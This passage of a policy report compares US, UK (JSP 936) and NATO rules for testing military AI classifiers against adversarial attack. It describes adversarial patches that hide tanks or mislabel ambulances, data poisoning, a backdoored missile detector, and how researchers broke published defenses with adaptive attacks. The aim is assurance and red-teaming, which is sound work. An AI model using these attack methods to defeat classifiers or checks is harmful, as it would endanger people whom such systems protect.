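One objection to the clause is that its test doesn't match what an enemy can do on the battlefield. An enemy with paint cannot shift every pixel by 8 units, but can change a small part of the image a great deal. A classifier that fails the digital test might therefore still recognize most painted tanks, because distance and glare spoil the pattern, while one that passes might miss a tank with a bold patch. Passing also doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. These are good reasons to follow the software test with printed patches and real vehicles, but weaker reasons to skip it, since a failure under a plausible threat model gives developers something to fix before anyone pays for a field trial.

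The larger problem is that the tools are optional and their settings are adjustable. A program could run HEART with a limit of 1 instead of 8, report that the classifier recognized 93% of tanks and claim to have met the AI manual's rule on evasion. DOT&E could prevent this in a way that better software could not, by insisting on justified settings and a field trial before it approves a test plan. SIGNAL Media reports that DOT&E is one of SABER's partners, so DOT&E staff may be able to learn from the exercises which attacks work outside the laboratory and ask programs to test against them.

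## Adversarial threats in the UK's JSP 936

In the US, DOT&E can stop a weak adversarial test by refusing to approve the test plan. The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on programs to show, with a written argument and evidence, that their AI is dependable enough to use. Its rules are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Part 1 of JSP 936.

Version 1.1 of JSP 936, dated November 2024, seems to be the latest edition. The ministry had issued the policy internally by May 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). It promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review was due in 2026. AGORA still listed version 1.1 in April 2026, and no later edition has been found.

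### Scope and binding force

JSP 936 covers AI across UK defence, whatever its degree of autonomy, except low-risk tools such as predictive text on phones. It applies to all ministry staff, from researchers and trials units to the people who use the equipment. It explicitly includes object-recognition software for surveillance, so it should also cover headquarters software that searches drone video for targets, which Directive 3000.09 probably excludes. It also covers language models, which DOT&E's AI manual leaves out.

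"Must" makes an action compulsory. "Should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible, which is weaker than the Pentagon's "should". But an auditor who finds an unmet "must" may be looking at a permitted exception. In a cover note, the ministry calls the policy in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply, but the note sets no deadline. A program can also tailor requirements that its AI cannot meet, provided it assesses and manages the added risk.

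### What programs have to do about attack

The table lists the main duties in Part 1 that bear on adversarial attack, testing and monitoring.

| Paragraph | What the program does | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Tests civilian autonomous systems bought for military use for drops in performance | Must |
| 36 | Takes particular note of what an adversary might do to such systems | Should |
| 76 | Sets performance targets for the operating conditions and demonstrates them with a confidence that matches the risk | Must |
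| 78 | Defines and demonstrates a suitable response to reasonably expected inputs outside the design | Must |
| 79–80 | Analyses reasonable security threats and puts safeguards in place | Must |
| 81 | Reduces the ways an adversary could attack the AI | Should |
| 81 | Tells the risk owner about known vulnerabilities that remain | Must |
| 170–171 | Demonstrates the AI in realistic edge cases, and shows that it behaves safely outside its intended conditions | Must |
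| 172 | Tests both old and new behavior after an update | Must |
| 179–180 | Monitors the surroundings and the AI's performance in use, at an appropriate rate | Must |
| 193 | Considers adversarial as well as benign environments in risk analyses | Should |
| 196–197 | Analyses data poisoning, and misleading inputs that induce incorrect outputs | Must |
| 202 | Documents where training and test data came from, so that they contain no vulnerabilities planted by an adversary | Must |
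| 209 | Assures behavior when the AI may leave its intended conditions, including through adversarial action | Must |

Paragraph 197 describes evasion well without using the word, but it only requires analysis. Security staff could meet that requirement with an accurate written account of adversarial patches, without printing one and testing the system against it. The US live-fire rule is stricter because it requires testers to include evasion in the test itself.

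Part 1 does not require a red team or refer to a catalogue of attacks. The UK government's civilian *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* does refer to such catalogues, listing the NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS among its references. The National Cyber Security Centre has also published a common language for attacks on machine learning, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. Paragraph 25 of JSP 936 requires organizations developing AI to review the latest government and commercial guidance and consider using it, so a weapons program must look at such documents but does not have to follow them.

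Several of the testing duties depend on the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the designers intend the AI to work, so whoever defines the domain also decides how hard the test will be. If the hypothetical drone's domain includes tanks with adversarial patches, the program must demonstrate that the drone meets its performance targets against them. If patches fall outside the domain, the program mainly has to show that the drone responds safely. When a patch hides a tank and the drone flies past without firing, it has arguably responded safely, although it has failed its mission.

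The ministry also uses different terms from the Pentagon. JSP 936 Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to handle inputs outside the system's intended design and treats protection against adversarial action as part of security, so a classifier described as "robust" may never have been tested against an attack.

### Who signs for the risk

Each use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and impact of harm. The rating determines who approves it.

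| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The ministry's main divisions, such as the Army or Royal Navy, which can delegate the decision |

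The rating reflects the risk that remains if safeguards are in place and "working as intended", which is a poor assumption when the enemy adapts. Suppose a program recognizes that a painted pattern could make an ambulance look like a tank, and rates the risk as severe. It adds a filter against such patterns and lowers the rating to moderate, so the Army can approve the drone without going to the Second Permanent Under Secretary. If a red team later beats the filter with an adaptive attack, the original rating was more accurate. An adversarial test can therefore change who must approve the drone, but only if it happens early enough or the program reopens the rating.

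The rating also concerns *ethical* risk. A pattern that endangers an ambulance clearly counts, but one that only hides a tank is mainly a risk to the mission. Ministry policy gives special attention to AI that applies physical force. Even for such systems, Part 1 seems to require referral to the central AI policy unit only when the ethical risk is high enough.

The Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) in each main division must ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. The division's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the RAISOs' first year, states that RAISOs do not test or certify AI systems. A RAISO can ask whether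 a red team attacked a drone, but someone else has to judge whether the attack was an adequate test.

### A British drone program

If the hypothetical drone were British, its program would start with the ethical risk assessment and a legal review. Engineers would then look for hazards that the AI introduces, including security hazards, and report them to whoever is responsible for the whole drone's safety. Poisoning and other AI-specific attacks must appear in the wider safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

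Part 1 suggests that an AI replacing an existing method may only need to perform at least as well overall. A target based on overall performance can miss a weakness that an enemy could exploit. Suppose soldiers correctly identify 85% of vehicles, with or without adversarial patches, while the classifier identifies 95% of ordinary vehicles and 40% of patched ones. The classifier is better on average until the enemy patches about 18% of its vehicles. A program that used this comparison would need a separate target for patched vehicles.

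The program must keep training, test and verification data separate, and a separate team uses the verification data. The lead tester could add new adversarial patches to the verification data and argue that they are "realistic edge cases", which the program must cover. Part 1 supports this argument but does not settle it.

JSP 936's rule on updates after fielding is clearer than the corresponding US text, which calls for "appropriate" further testing. If the drone recognized a tank with a particular patch before retraining, the program must check that existing behavior again afterward. The duty to monitor performance is harder to enforce. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that it has not yet led to concrete terms in contracts, so a supplier may have no obligation to provide the data.

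Part 1 requires a response to bad results but leaves much to judgment. A program must tell the risk owner about known vulnerabilities, and the risk owner may accept them. But if a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it. Evidence that the enemy was getting the drone to select ambulances should trigger that rule. Part 1 also forbids adopting AI when uncertainty in the assurance process presents too much risk.

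### Where a red team's result enters an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a broad claim about a system into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. CDAO also wanted this kind of argument for Responsible AI. Powell and Oswald (2024), in a framework for UK national security, made the assurance case the central document for judging whether an AI system is suitable for deployment. JSP 936 requires safety cases and recommends evidence for the claims about verification, but does not prescribe one format for the whole argument.

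For the drone, the main claim might be that an enemy cannot readily cause it to strike an ambulance. Three narrower claims could support it:

- The classifier rarely labels an ambulance as a tank, even when the ambulance carries an adversarial pattern. The evidence is the red team's report.
- Operators reject most of the false labels that remain. The evidence is a trial with trained operators.
- Nobody has poisoned the training data. The evidence is a record of where the images came from, with checks on a sample.

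Suppose the red team has a copy of the model and 30 days, and its best pattern makes the classifier label 35% of ambulances as tanks. The first claim has failed. The program could retrain the classifier or rely more on the operators. If the operators rejected 90% of the false labels, they would still approve strikes on 3.5% of the ambulances. A reviewer might notice that the operators' trial took place in full daylight. If they rejected only 60% at dusk, the figure would rise to 14%. Two separate test reports could easily have hidden this problem, but the case shows which trial is missing.

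The program could also save its case by limiting the main claim to daylight, which is legitimate if commanders actually keep the drone on the ground at dusk.

A well-organized case can still rest on weak evidence. Reviewers look for claims without evidence and evidence with no clear role, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which draws on a standard for diagrams of such arguments. A test with an old adversarial patch from a research paper would pass both checks if the program attached it to the claim about the classifier, and only someone who understands attacks would see that it proves little.

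Specialists may also disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions about certifying autonomous machinery, warned that objective criteria for accepting a case are hard to find and that auditors need expertise in both safety and data science. In their annual statements, the RAISOs all named a shortage of qualified and experienced staff as their biggest challenge. Powell and Oswald warned that assurance can easily become rubber-stamping if the organizations buying AI do not examine it closely.

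### The unpublished second part

Part 2, the guidance on carrying out Part 1, was planned for 2024, according to the cover note. The note also listed interim guidance available inside the ministry, including sets of assurance questions and a framework for ethical risk. Part 2 existed by July 2025, but AI Knowledge Tree's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a page accompanying a set of discussion cards, told readers to ask their contact at the ministry or its laboratory for access. The page said this might change, but no public copy has appeared.

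The AI Knowledge Tree cards reveal a little of what Part 2 contains. One mentions a tool in an appendix for identifying the people a system may affect. Another advises developers to stress-test AI and to plan a response to adversarial interference, such as switching to a safe mode or alerting an operator. This advice is sensible, but the card is meant to start discussions and does not show what instructions Part 2 gives to programs.

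In early 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre issued an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's note, describes the handbook's templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and risks, and its map of assurance steps and evidence. Suppliers may therefore know fairly well what paperwork to submit, though the legal and ethical part was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

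Outsiders can use Part 1 to check who has which duty, but they cannot see the guidance that separates a "major" risk from a "severe" one. If the ministry announced that it had rated an armed drone a moderate risk, they could not repeat the assessment. It is reasonable to keep a particular weapon's weaknesses secret, but harder to justify secrecy for a general method of rating risk, since an enemy would learn little from it about how to fool a particular classifier.

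### Evidence from British practice

British researchers can attack image classifiers. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new defence technology, has supported the company Advai since 2020. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* describes printed patterns that Advai developed with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). According to Advai's chief executive, the patterns can make a drone mistake a van for a tree or miss it altogether. He said that Advai can design them with or without a copy of the target model, and can make them resemble ordinary patterns. The page promotes DASA's investment and does not report how often the patterns work or at what distances. It is evidence of expertise that weapons programs could draw on, but it does not show that any weapon has been tested.

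Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study on the government's website, describes using attacks to find the points beyond which a model is likely to fail. Managers then restrict the model's use to safer conditions. Advai acknowledges that its testing is not exhaustive and needs continual expert review. The case study is the vendor's own account, and it provides no measurements and names no defence system.

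The method fits JSP 936, which also relies on stated operating conditions, but it works better for natural failures than for attacks. A commander can see fog and ground a drone, but may not know that the enemy has started using a new pattern, so a rule against flying where such patterns are present would be hard to follow.

The Model Arena, a platform that runs competing suppliers' models through the same tests, provides more direct evidence. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot, developed with Advai, that would assess up to 100 models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements such as JSP 936. Advai (2025) defines "security" here as consistent behavior under adversarial conditions. The platform filters models before fuller testing, so a good score does not clear a model for fielding.

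In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence opened a Model Arena competition that resembles the hypothetical drone program. Its notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, sought software to detect military objects from autonomous drones in a swarm. The notice said models would be judged on their performance as well as on what suppliers wrote about them. It doesn't mention an adversarial test or a pass mark, but the competition may include both, since suppliers were due to hear about the evaluation at a separate session.

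The ministry's report on the first year of RAISOs is mainly about organization. It describes responsible AI in the ministry as at a "formative stage" and the work of turning policy into guidance for particular uses as still under way. It gives no test results and no count of programs that changed a system after testing. Independent reviewers Cockburn and Farrow found similar gaps. They identified eight areas of difficulty in applying Part 1, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

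Parliament has pushed the ministry in two directions. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to "proceed with caution" and found that its practice had fallen short of its promises on responsible AI, Computer Weekly reported. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, published in January 2025, focused more on slow adoption. The Stack's *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset* reported that the committee complained the department did not act as though AI were transformative. Emma Lewell-Buck, presenting the report, said it did not focus on ethics because the Lords had already covered safety and legal compliance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). But the Lords reported before JSP 936 existed, so they could not assess how well programs apply it.

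Ministers' answers have not filled the gap. In April 2026 an MP asked how the AI in drones that look for explosives would meet robust standards of safety and reliability. In Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026), the defence minister Luke Pollard points to a requirement for trained people to keep control of decisions. That requirement does not help if the classifier misses a disguised bomb. The National Audit Office could examine the test records behind such answers. In April 2026 the latest work on its *Defence and national security* page included the ministry's accounts and a guide to cyber security, with no sign of an audit of AI testing.

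### A reasoned case compared with a test event

The UK and the US differ in emphasis. The strongest US rules on adversarial attack apply to live-fire and operational tests, while the strongest British rules require analysis, demonstration and a named person to accept the risk. JSP 936 also requires plenty of testing, and Americans also write assurance cases. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, organizes evidence around explicit claims, from the origin of training data to cyber test reports.

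A reasoned case can cover dangers that no test can rule out, such as backdoors, because the program can argue from the origin of its data, the controls on its suppliers and the limits on the drone's use. The program can also update the case after each retraining, whereas a test result describes the model on the day of the test. But the program chooses the claims and gathers most of the evidence, so a skilled writer can make inadequate testing look sufficient.

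A test event can produce a result that the program did not expect and cannot explain away. If DOT&E insists on a capable red team, the test will show whether the attack hides the tank from the drone. But officials learn very little from an easy attack, and even a hard one shows only how the drone handles the patterns and conditions that the team tried.

The American approach works better for evasion, because testers can measure the effect of a pattern and DOT&E can demand a better attempt. Part 1 creates no equivalent of DOT&E for AI. The British approach is better suited to poisoning, since much of the useful evidence is in records rather than on a test range. The UK could use both approaches without rewriting JSP 936. The heads of the ministry's main divisions are already responsible for issuing direction on AI in their own areas, so the Army, for example, could refuse to accept an assurance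 case for an AI-enabled weapon unless it included an independent red team's report.

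## Adversarial threats in NATO documents

American and British forces usually fight alongside allies, so they may depend on models that another country built and tested. NATO has no equivalent of DOT&E and cannot order a member country to test a weapon in a particular way, so it cannot impose a common adversarial test.

### What NATO can require

NATO decides by consensus, and each member keeps control of its own forces and buys most of its own weapons. Any NATO requirement on adversarial attack would therefore have to take one of three forms.

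| Instrument | How it takes effect | Whom it binds | What it could do about attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The allies endorse it | All allies and NATO bodies, but only politically | Commit them to protecting AI from manipulation |
| Standardization agreement (STANAG) | Each country decides whether to ratify it, and may register reservations | The countries that ratify it | Define attackers, test methods and even a pass mark |
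| Rule for NATO's own systems | NATO bodies adopt it and write it into contracts | NATO's headquarters, commands and agencies, and their suppliers | Make a supplier hand over its model to a red team |

NATO standards can be very specific. STANAG 4569, for example, sets protection levels for armored vehicles and lists the ammunition each level must stop. A similar agreement on AI could list the attacks a classifier must withstand, though a country that disliked the test could decline to ratify it.

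NATO has the most control over the systems it buys, but few of them are weapons. It owns radar aircraft and unarmed surveillance drones, while the allies own nearly all the missiles and armed drones. A rule for NATO's own systems would still affect weapons indirectly. If a painted pattern hid a tank from the software that searches a NATO drone's video, no ally would receive the tank's position.

### The 2021 strategy

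NATO defense ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). Only a summary of the strategy is public, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

In the summary, NATO and the allies commit to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, AI must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness will be tested within those use cases throughout its life. The allies can use "NATO and/or national certification procedures" for this.

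Each country's program defines its own use case, and that definition determines how hard the test will be, as with the operating conditions in JSP 936. A program that defines its use case as "identifying tanks in daylight" could test on ordinary images. If the use case were "identifying tanks whose crews are trying to hide them", it would be hard to leave adversarial patches out of the test.

According to a separate part of the summary, NATO expects hostile states and other groups to exploit "defects or limitations" in AI, and the allies "must strive" to protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. They also "should develop" security certification requirements, such as frameworks for analyzing threats and audits that stress-test AI.

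This is the most useful passage on adversarial attack in either of NATO's AI strategies. A threat analysis followed by a stress test is roughly what a red team does when it writes a threat model and then attacks the system. But the summary assigns this work to "Allies and NATO" jointly, with no deadline and no consequence if nobody does it. The duty to "strive" is also hard to breach, since a country could say it had tried. The only protective technology the passage mentions is AI-enabled cyber defense, which would not prevent physical attacks such as painting a tank to deceive an AI system.

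### The 2024 strategy

NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that it turned the earlier version's brief suggestions on testing into something "much more detailed and directive". That description fits the plans for test facilities, but the public summary has less on attacks against models than its predecessor.

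NATO plans to build "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using test centers affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for new defense technology. It wants these centers to determine whether AI is safe to use and complies with the six principles by testing it under "a variety of technological, procedural and operational conditions". That phrase could cover a red team's attack, but a center could also satisfy it without simulating an attack, for example by testing in snow or over a slow data link.

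In the same summary, NATO acknowledges that it needs a better understanding of which testers, laboratories and certification bodies exist and how mature they are. Nearly three years earlier, in its 2021 strategy, NATO had already said it expected its AI test centers to develop best practices for the allies. Knowing what each center can do is especially important for adversarial testing, because a center with an excellent drone range may have nobody who knows how to attack a neural network.

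The revised 2024 summary has a section called "Minimising adversarial interference and protecting against the adversarial use of AI", but its three paragraphs are about international norms, disinformation and strategic foresight. They do not mention poisoning, evasion or any other attack on a model. The 2021 recommendation on security certification and stress-testing does not reappear. NATO may still intend to follow that recommendation, since the new strategy builds on the old one and does not withdraw it. But an official who read only the 2024 summary would learn that enemies may use AI against the alliance, and very little about how enemies might defeat the alliance's AI systems.

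One of the desired outcomes is "measurable steps to integrate AI" into the allies' forces, through commitments in NATO's defense planning. No corresponding outcome covers how well the AI performs under attack. An ally could therefore show measurable progress by fielding a classifier that no red team had tested.

### The missing certification standard

In 2022 NATO gave the job of turning its principles into practical checks to a new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. According to a summary of the Board's establishment dated 13 October 2022 (NATO, 2022), each country nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, business or civil society. The relevant fields include computer science, engineering, law and philosophy, but the summary does not require experience in testing weapons or attacking models.

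One of the Board's main tasks was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO specified a "process standard", so it would presumably set requirements for how projects are carried out and no performance thresholds. Such a standard could still have been strict about adversarial attack, for instance by requiring every project to write a threat model and give an independent red team a copy of the AI model.

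The standard was meant to bind NATO's own bodies but not the allies, which could adopt the Board's work if they wished. Project owners would periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. Self-assessment is weak for adversarial testing, because a team that has never considered evasion is unlikely to notice the omission. NATO also instructed the Board not to "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

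The Board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of the year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that new AI and data projects complied with international law and with NATO's norms and values. C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023) reported that on 28 November a senior NATO official still expected the standard to be finished that year. He said it would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances".

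There is no public sign that NATO finished the certification standard. Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides from NATO headquarters dated 23 May, lists the alliance's main AI and data policies since 2021, and the list includes no issued certification standard. The slides say the Board's task is to produce "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices", and that one of the main challenges is that technology is developing faster than rules and standards. The public summary of the revised strategy, released seven weeks later, does not mention the Board.

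The Board may have stopped work on the standard, turned it into toolkits and assessments, or issued it only inside NATO. The missed deadline and the broader description of the Board's task make one of the first two explanations more likely, but they don't prove it. NATO wrote that its bodies would ensure compliance with the standard "once issued", so that duty never began if the Board never issued it.

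There is also no public sign of a STANAG on the adversarial robustness of AI from 2025 or 2026. NATO does have places where it could test this robustness. Its page *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated in July 2026, shows drones at a testing and demonstration event at the NATO Innovation Range in Latvia. A range like this would suit a trial in which drones fly over vehicles with adversarial patches, but the event is not evidence that anyone has held such a trial. Outside NATO, a working group of the European Defence Agency, an EU body, discusses adversarial attacks in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*.

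### What NATO's researchers have studied

NATO's scientists have discussed attacks on models more directly than its strategies have. In its Science and Technology Organization (STO), researchers from member and partner countries form temporary groups to work on a shared problem. STO reports can inform a standard but are not binding.

De Marchi, Sharp and eight colleagues (2021) described the work of one such group in *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which won the best paper award at an STO symposium on AI in hybrid military operations. They argued that many projects study how to manipulate learned models, while too few study how to make them robust. They thought robust models might require fundamental changes in training, testing and validation. Their summary sets out a research agenda and reports no measured failure rates.

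The researchers' main example is a customer who buys a finished missile detector that the supplier has trained not to report one particular type of missile. They asked whether the model could be so large and complex that the customer would never detect the manipulation. Inspecting millions of parameters would probably not reveal it. Testing the detector with recordings of that missile would, but recordings of an enemy's newest missile are scarce and usually secret. One ally might have recordings that another lacks, which is a good reason for allies to pool their test data.

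De Marchi and colleagues planned to study how suppliers should document their systems, so that customers can avoid buying one with a hidden flaw. They also argued that military users should be able to prove both robustness and accountability, which includes recording a model's decisions as it makes them so that someone can check them later. For a drone, this could mean saving the image behind every classification, including those where it found no target. After a failed mission, investigators could then look for a pattern that hid a tank.

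The researchers also wanted sensor input to be unpredictable enough that an enemy could not compromise the analysis with fake data. Varying a drone's direction of approach might do this, though an enemy who learned of it could design a pattern for several angles.

Attacks on models became a main theme of NATO's research gradually. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* sorted the organization's AI research from 2010 to 2021 into seven areas, including advanced algorithms, surveillance, logistics and unmanned vehicles. None was devoted to robustness and security, though several could include such work.

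In October 2025 the STO held a symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems in McLean, Virginia. The NATO S&T Journal invited selected speakers to submit longer papers for a special issue, with manuscripts due in February 2026. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist worked with a Washington think tank on a study of how adversaries might counter AI-enabled capabilities. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists interviews, a workshop, scenario modeling and a scan of future trends as its methods. These methods can help officials decide which enemies to prepare for but do not measure how a particular model performs under attack.

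### Accepting another ally's tests

NATO wants "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance". Allies that share models have to either trust each other's tests or repeat them. The reliability principle allows national certification but does not specify whether one country should accept another's certificate.

Suppose one ally has developed a vehicle classifier for a reusable drone that stays over friendly territory. Its red team assumes that the enemy can watch the drone but has no copy of the model. After ten days, the team's best pattern hides 12% of tanks from the classifier. The government certifies that the classifier "recognizes 88% of tanks under adversarial attack" and keeps the rest of the report secret.

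A second ally buys the classifier for a munition that flies deep into enemy territory and explodes on its target. It fires 200 of them, and 5% fail to explode, leaving about ten for the enemy to find. If the buyer's own red team had spent 30 days with a copy of the model, the best pattern it found might have hidden 55% of tanks from the classifier. The seller's test was honest and its figure was correct, but only for an enemy who had never obtained the weapon.

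The sale also makes the seller's own test outdated, even though the seller has changed neither its drone nor its tactics. The seller assumed that the enemy had no copy of the model. Once the enemy has copied the model from a munition, that assumption is false, and the enemy can design patterns that hide tanks from the seller's drones as well. An ally that shares a model therefore needs to reconsider its threat model each time another country uses the model in a new way.

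The seller has reason to keep its threat model secret, because disclosing it may reveal what the seller's intelligence services know about the enemy and which attacks its testers never tried. But the seller can provide more than a certificate without publishing everything.

| What the seller shares | What the buyer can do with it | Risk to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate | Confirm that someone carried out a test | Very small |
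| The attacker's level of access, the length of the search and the worst result | Judge whether the test fits its own use of the model | A leak shows in outline which enemies the seller prepared for |
| The full report and the patterns | Repeat the test and try to improve the attacks | A leak gives the enemy working patterns |
| The model, with permission to attack it | Run its own red team under its own threat model | The buyer, or a spy in its laboratory, learns the model's weaknesses |

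A STANAG could require that any shared model come with at least a record of what access the test attacker had, how long the search for attacks lasted, and the worst result. The allies would not have to agree on a pass mark or exchange the patterns that fool the model. With this record, the buyer in the example would have seen at once that the test assumed an enemy without a copy of the model. The agreement would also have to identify the version of the model, since the buyer may retrain it on its own images.

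Common definitions would be just as important. The Pentagon and the UK ministry define robustness differently, so an American official who read in a British report that a classifier was "robust" could reasonably but wrongly assume that a red team had attacked it.

A shared test center could solve part of the secrecy problem. The seller would give the center its model, the buyer would give it a threat model, and both would receive the score without seeing each other's secrets. This would be a good use for the testing landscape in the 2024 strategy. But the center would collect many allies' models and the patterns that defeat them, so it would need exceptionally good protection against spies.

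## Why the documents require processes and not numerical thresholds

None of the Pentagon's directive, manuals and guidebooks, the UK's JSP 936 or NATO's public strategies sets a score that an AI-enabled weapon must reach under adversarial attack. Officials have explained this only in part. CDAO told programs to expect no "magic" numbers for responsible AI, and the Pentagon's developmental test office warned that setting criteria too early can interfere with development. Research on adversarial attacks gives stronger reasons, but there are reasonable counterarguments to most of them.

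### A different score for each threat model

A robustness score depends on both the model and the attacker, so RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers built to resist attack, keeps separate lists for different attackers. *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines how much ordinary accuracy these classifiers lose, took 98 models from a list that lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and 20 from a list that limits the overall size of the change instead. Both lists use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Another 30 models came from a list that uses larger photographs and a limit of 4 steps per pixel.

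A classifier that scores well against one kind of change may do badly against another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which accuracy could fall below 10% when researchers shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images but kept their brightness. If a requirement limited the change to each pixel, officials would learn little from it about how well a classifier recognizes a tank repainted in an unusual color.

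A program could write the threat model into the requirement by stating how large a patch may be, where the enemy can put it and whether the enemy has a copy of the model. MIL-STD-461 similarly sets its limits for stated frequencies and field strengths, and nobody expects it to cover every hazard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small pixel changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. A necessary condition can still justify a minimum score, because a model that fails it isn't robust. But for a weapon, the program has to choose a threat model that matters in the field.

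### Defenses that passed their authors' tests

Testing with known attacks gives only an upper bound on robustness. If a classifier still recognizes 82% of tanks under the best adversarial patch found so far, a better patch may lower that figure. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker has to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

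Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Each was claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked by denying the attacker a useful gradient. The researchers replaced the missing gradient with an approximation, or averaged the gradient when the defense was random. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within each defense's original limits on image changes. Accuracy for the six fell to between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

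Researchers responded, and by 2020 nearly all of them tested their defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then examined 13 recent defenses and substantially reduced the claimed performance of every one. One defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to an image made the outputs jump and the gradient became misleading. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

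Another defense added noise to each image and treated large changes in the model's scores as a sign of attack. Its claimed detection rate for attacked images was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues designed images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise, and the defense detected none of them.

These results matter for weapons because the researchers who proposed the defenses had seriously tried to break them. A contractor could also run an adaptive attack in good faith, report 50%, and be just as wrong. Tramèr and colleagues used well-known techniques but had to tune them to each defense, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Requiring a particular software package therefore can't guarantee a hard test.

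Patch defenses have similar weaknesses. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2025) tested 11 of them on pedestrian detectors. An adaptive attack easily got past SAC, a defense that finds patches and removes them from the image. PAD, which does the same with a larger and more complex model, remained fairly robust but needed about 30 seconds per image. Unless the requirement also set a time limit, a contractor could meet a numerical threshold for robustness with a defense too slow for a moving drone.

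Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that can help testers notice a weak attack, such as a one-step attack doing better than one that takes many steps. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defense that shows none of the signs may still be weak. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack software may invalidate any certificate based on it, and compares attack programs to find those that best expose a model's weaknesses.

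The upper-bound problem casts much more doubt on a pass than on a failure. If a realistic patch clearly brings a classifier below the required score, no later discovery about attacks can raise its worst-case performance. A threshold can therefore give officials a sound reason to reject a weapon, even though meeting it doesn't prove that the weapon is robust. An independent red team reduces the risk that people will treat a pass as proof anyway, and the risk that contractors will look for the weakest attack the wording allows.

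### Benchmarks and certified bounds

RobustBench limits testers' ability to choose an easy test because it runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a short list of RobustBench results, ranks a 2023 model first, with 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel by 8 steps. A 2021 model scores 66.1%. CodeSOTA lists only three models, so a higher score may exist. Both scores are well above the 47% that adversarial training achieved in 2018 under nearly the same limit.

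Robustness may level off before 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes research in which larger models and more data improved robustness on CIFAR-10, but only up to about 90%. One reason is that some of the altered images also fool people. To meet a 95% requirement under those conditions, a model would have to correctly classify some images that no longer show a recognizable object. Rando and colleagues call resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

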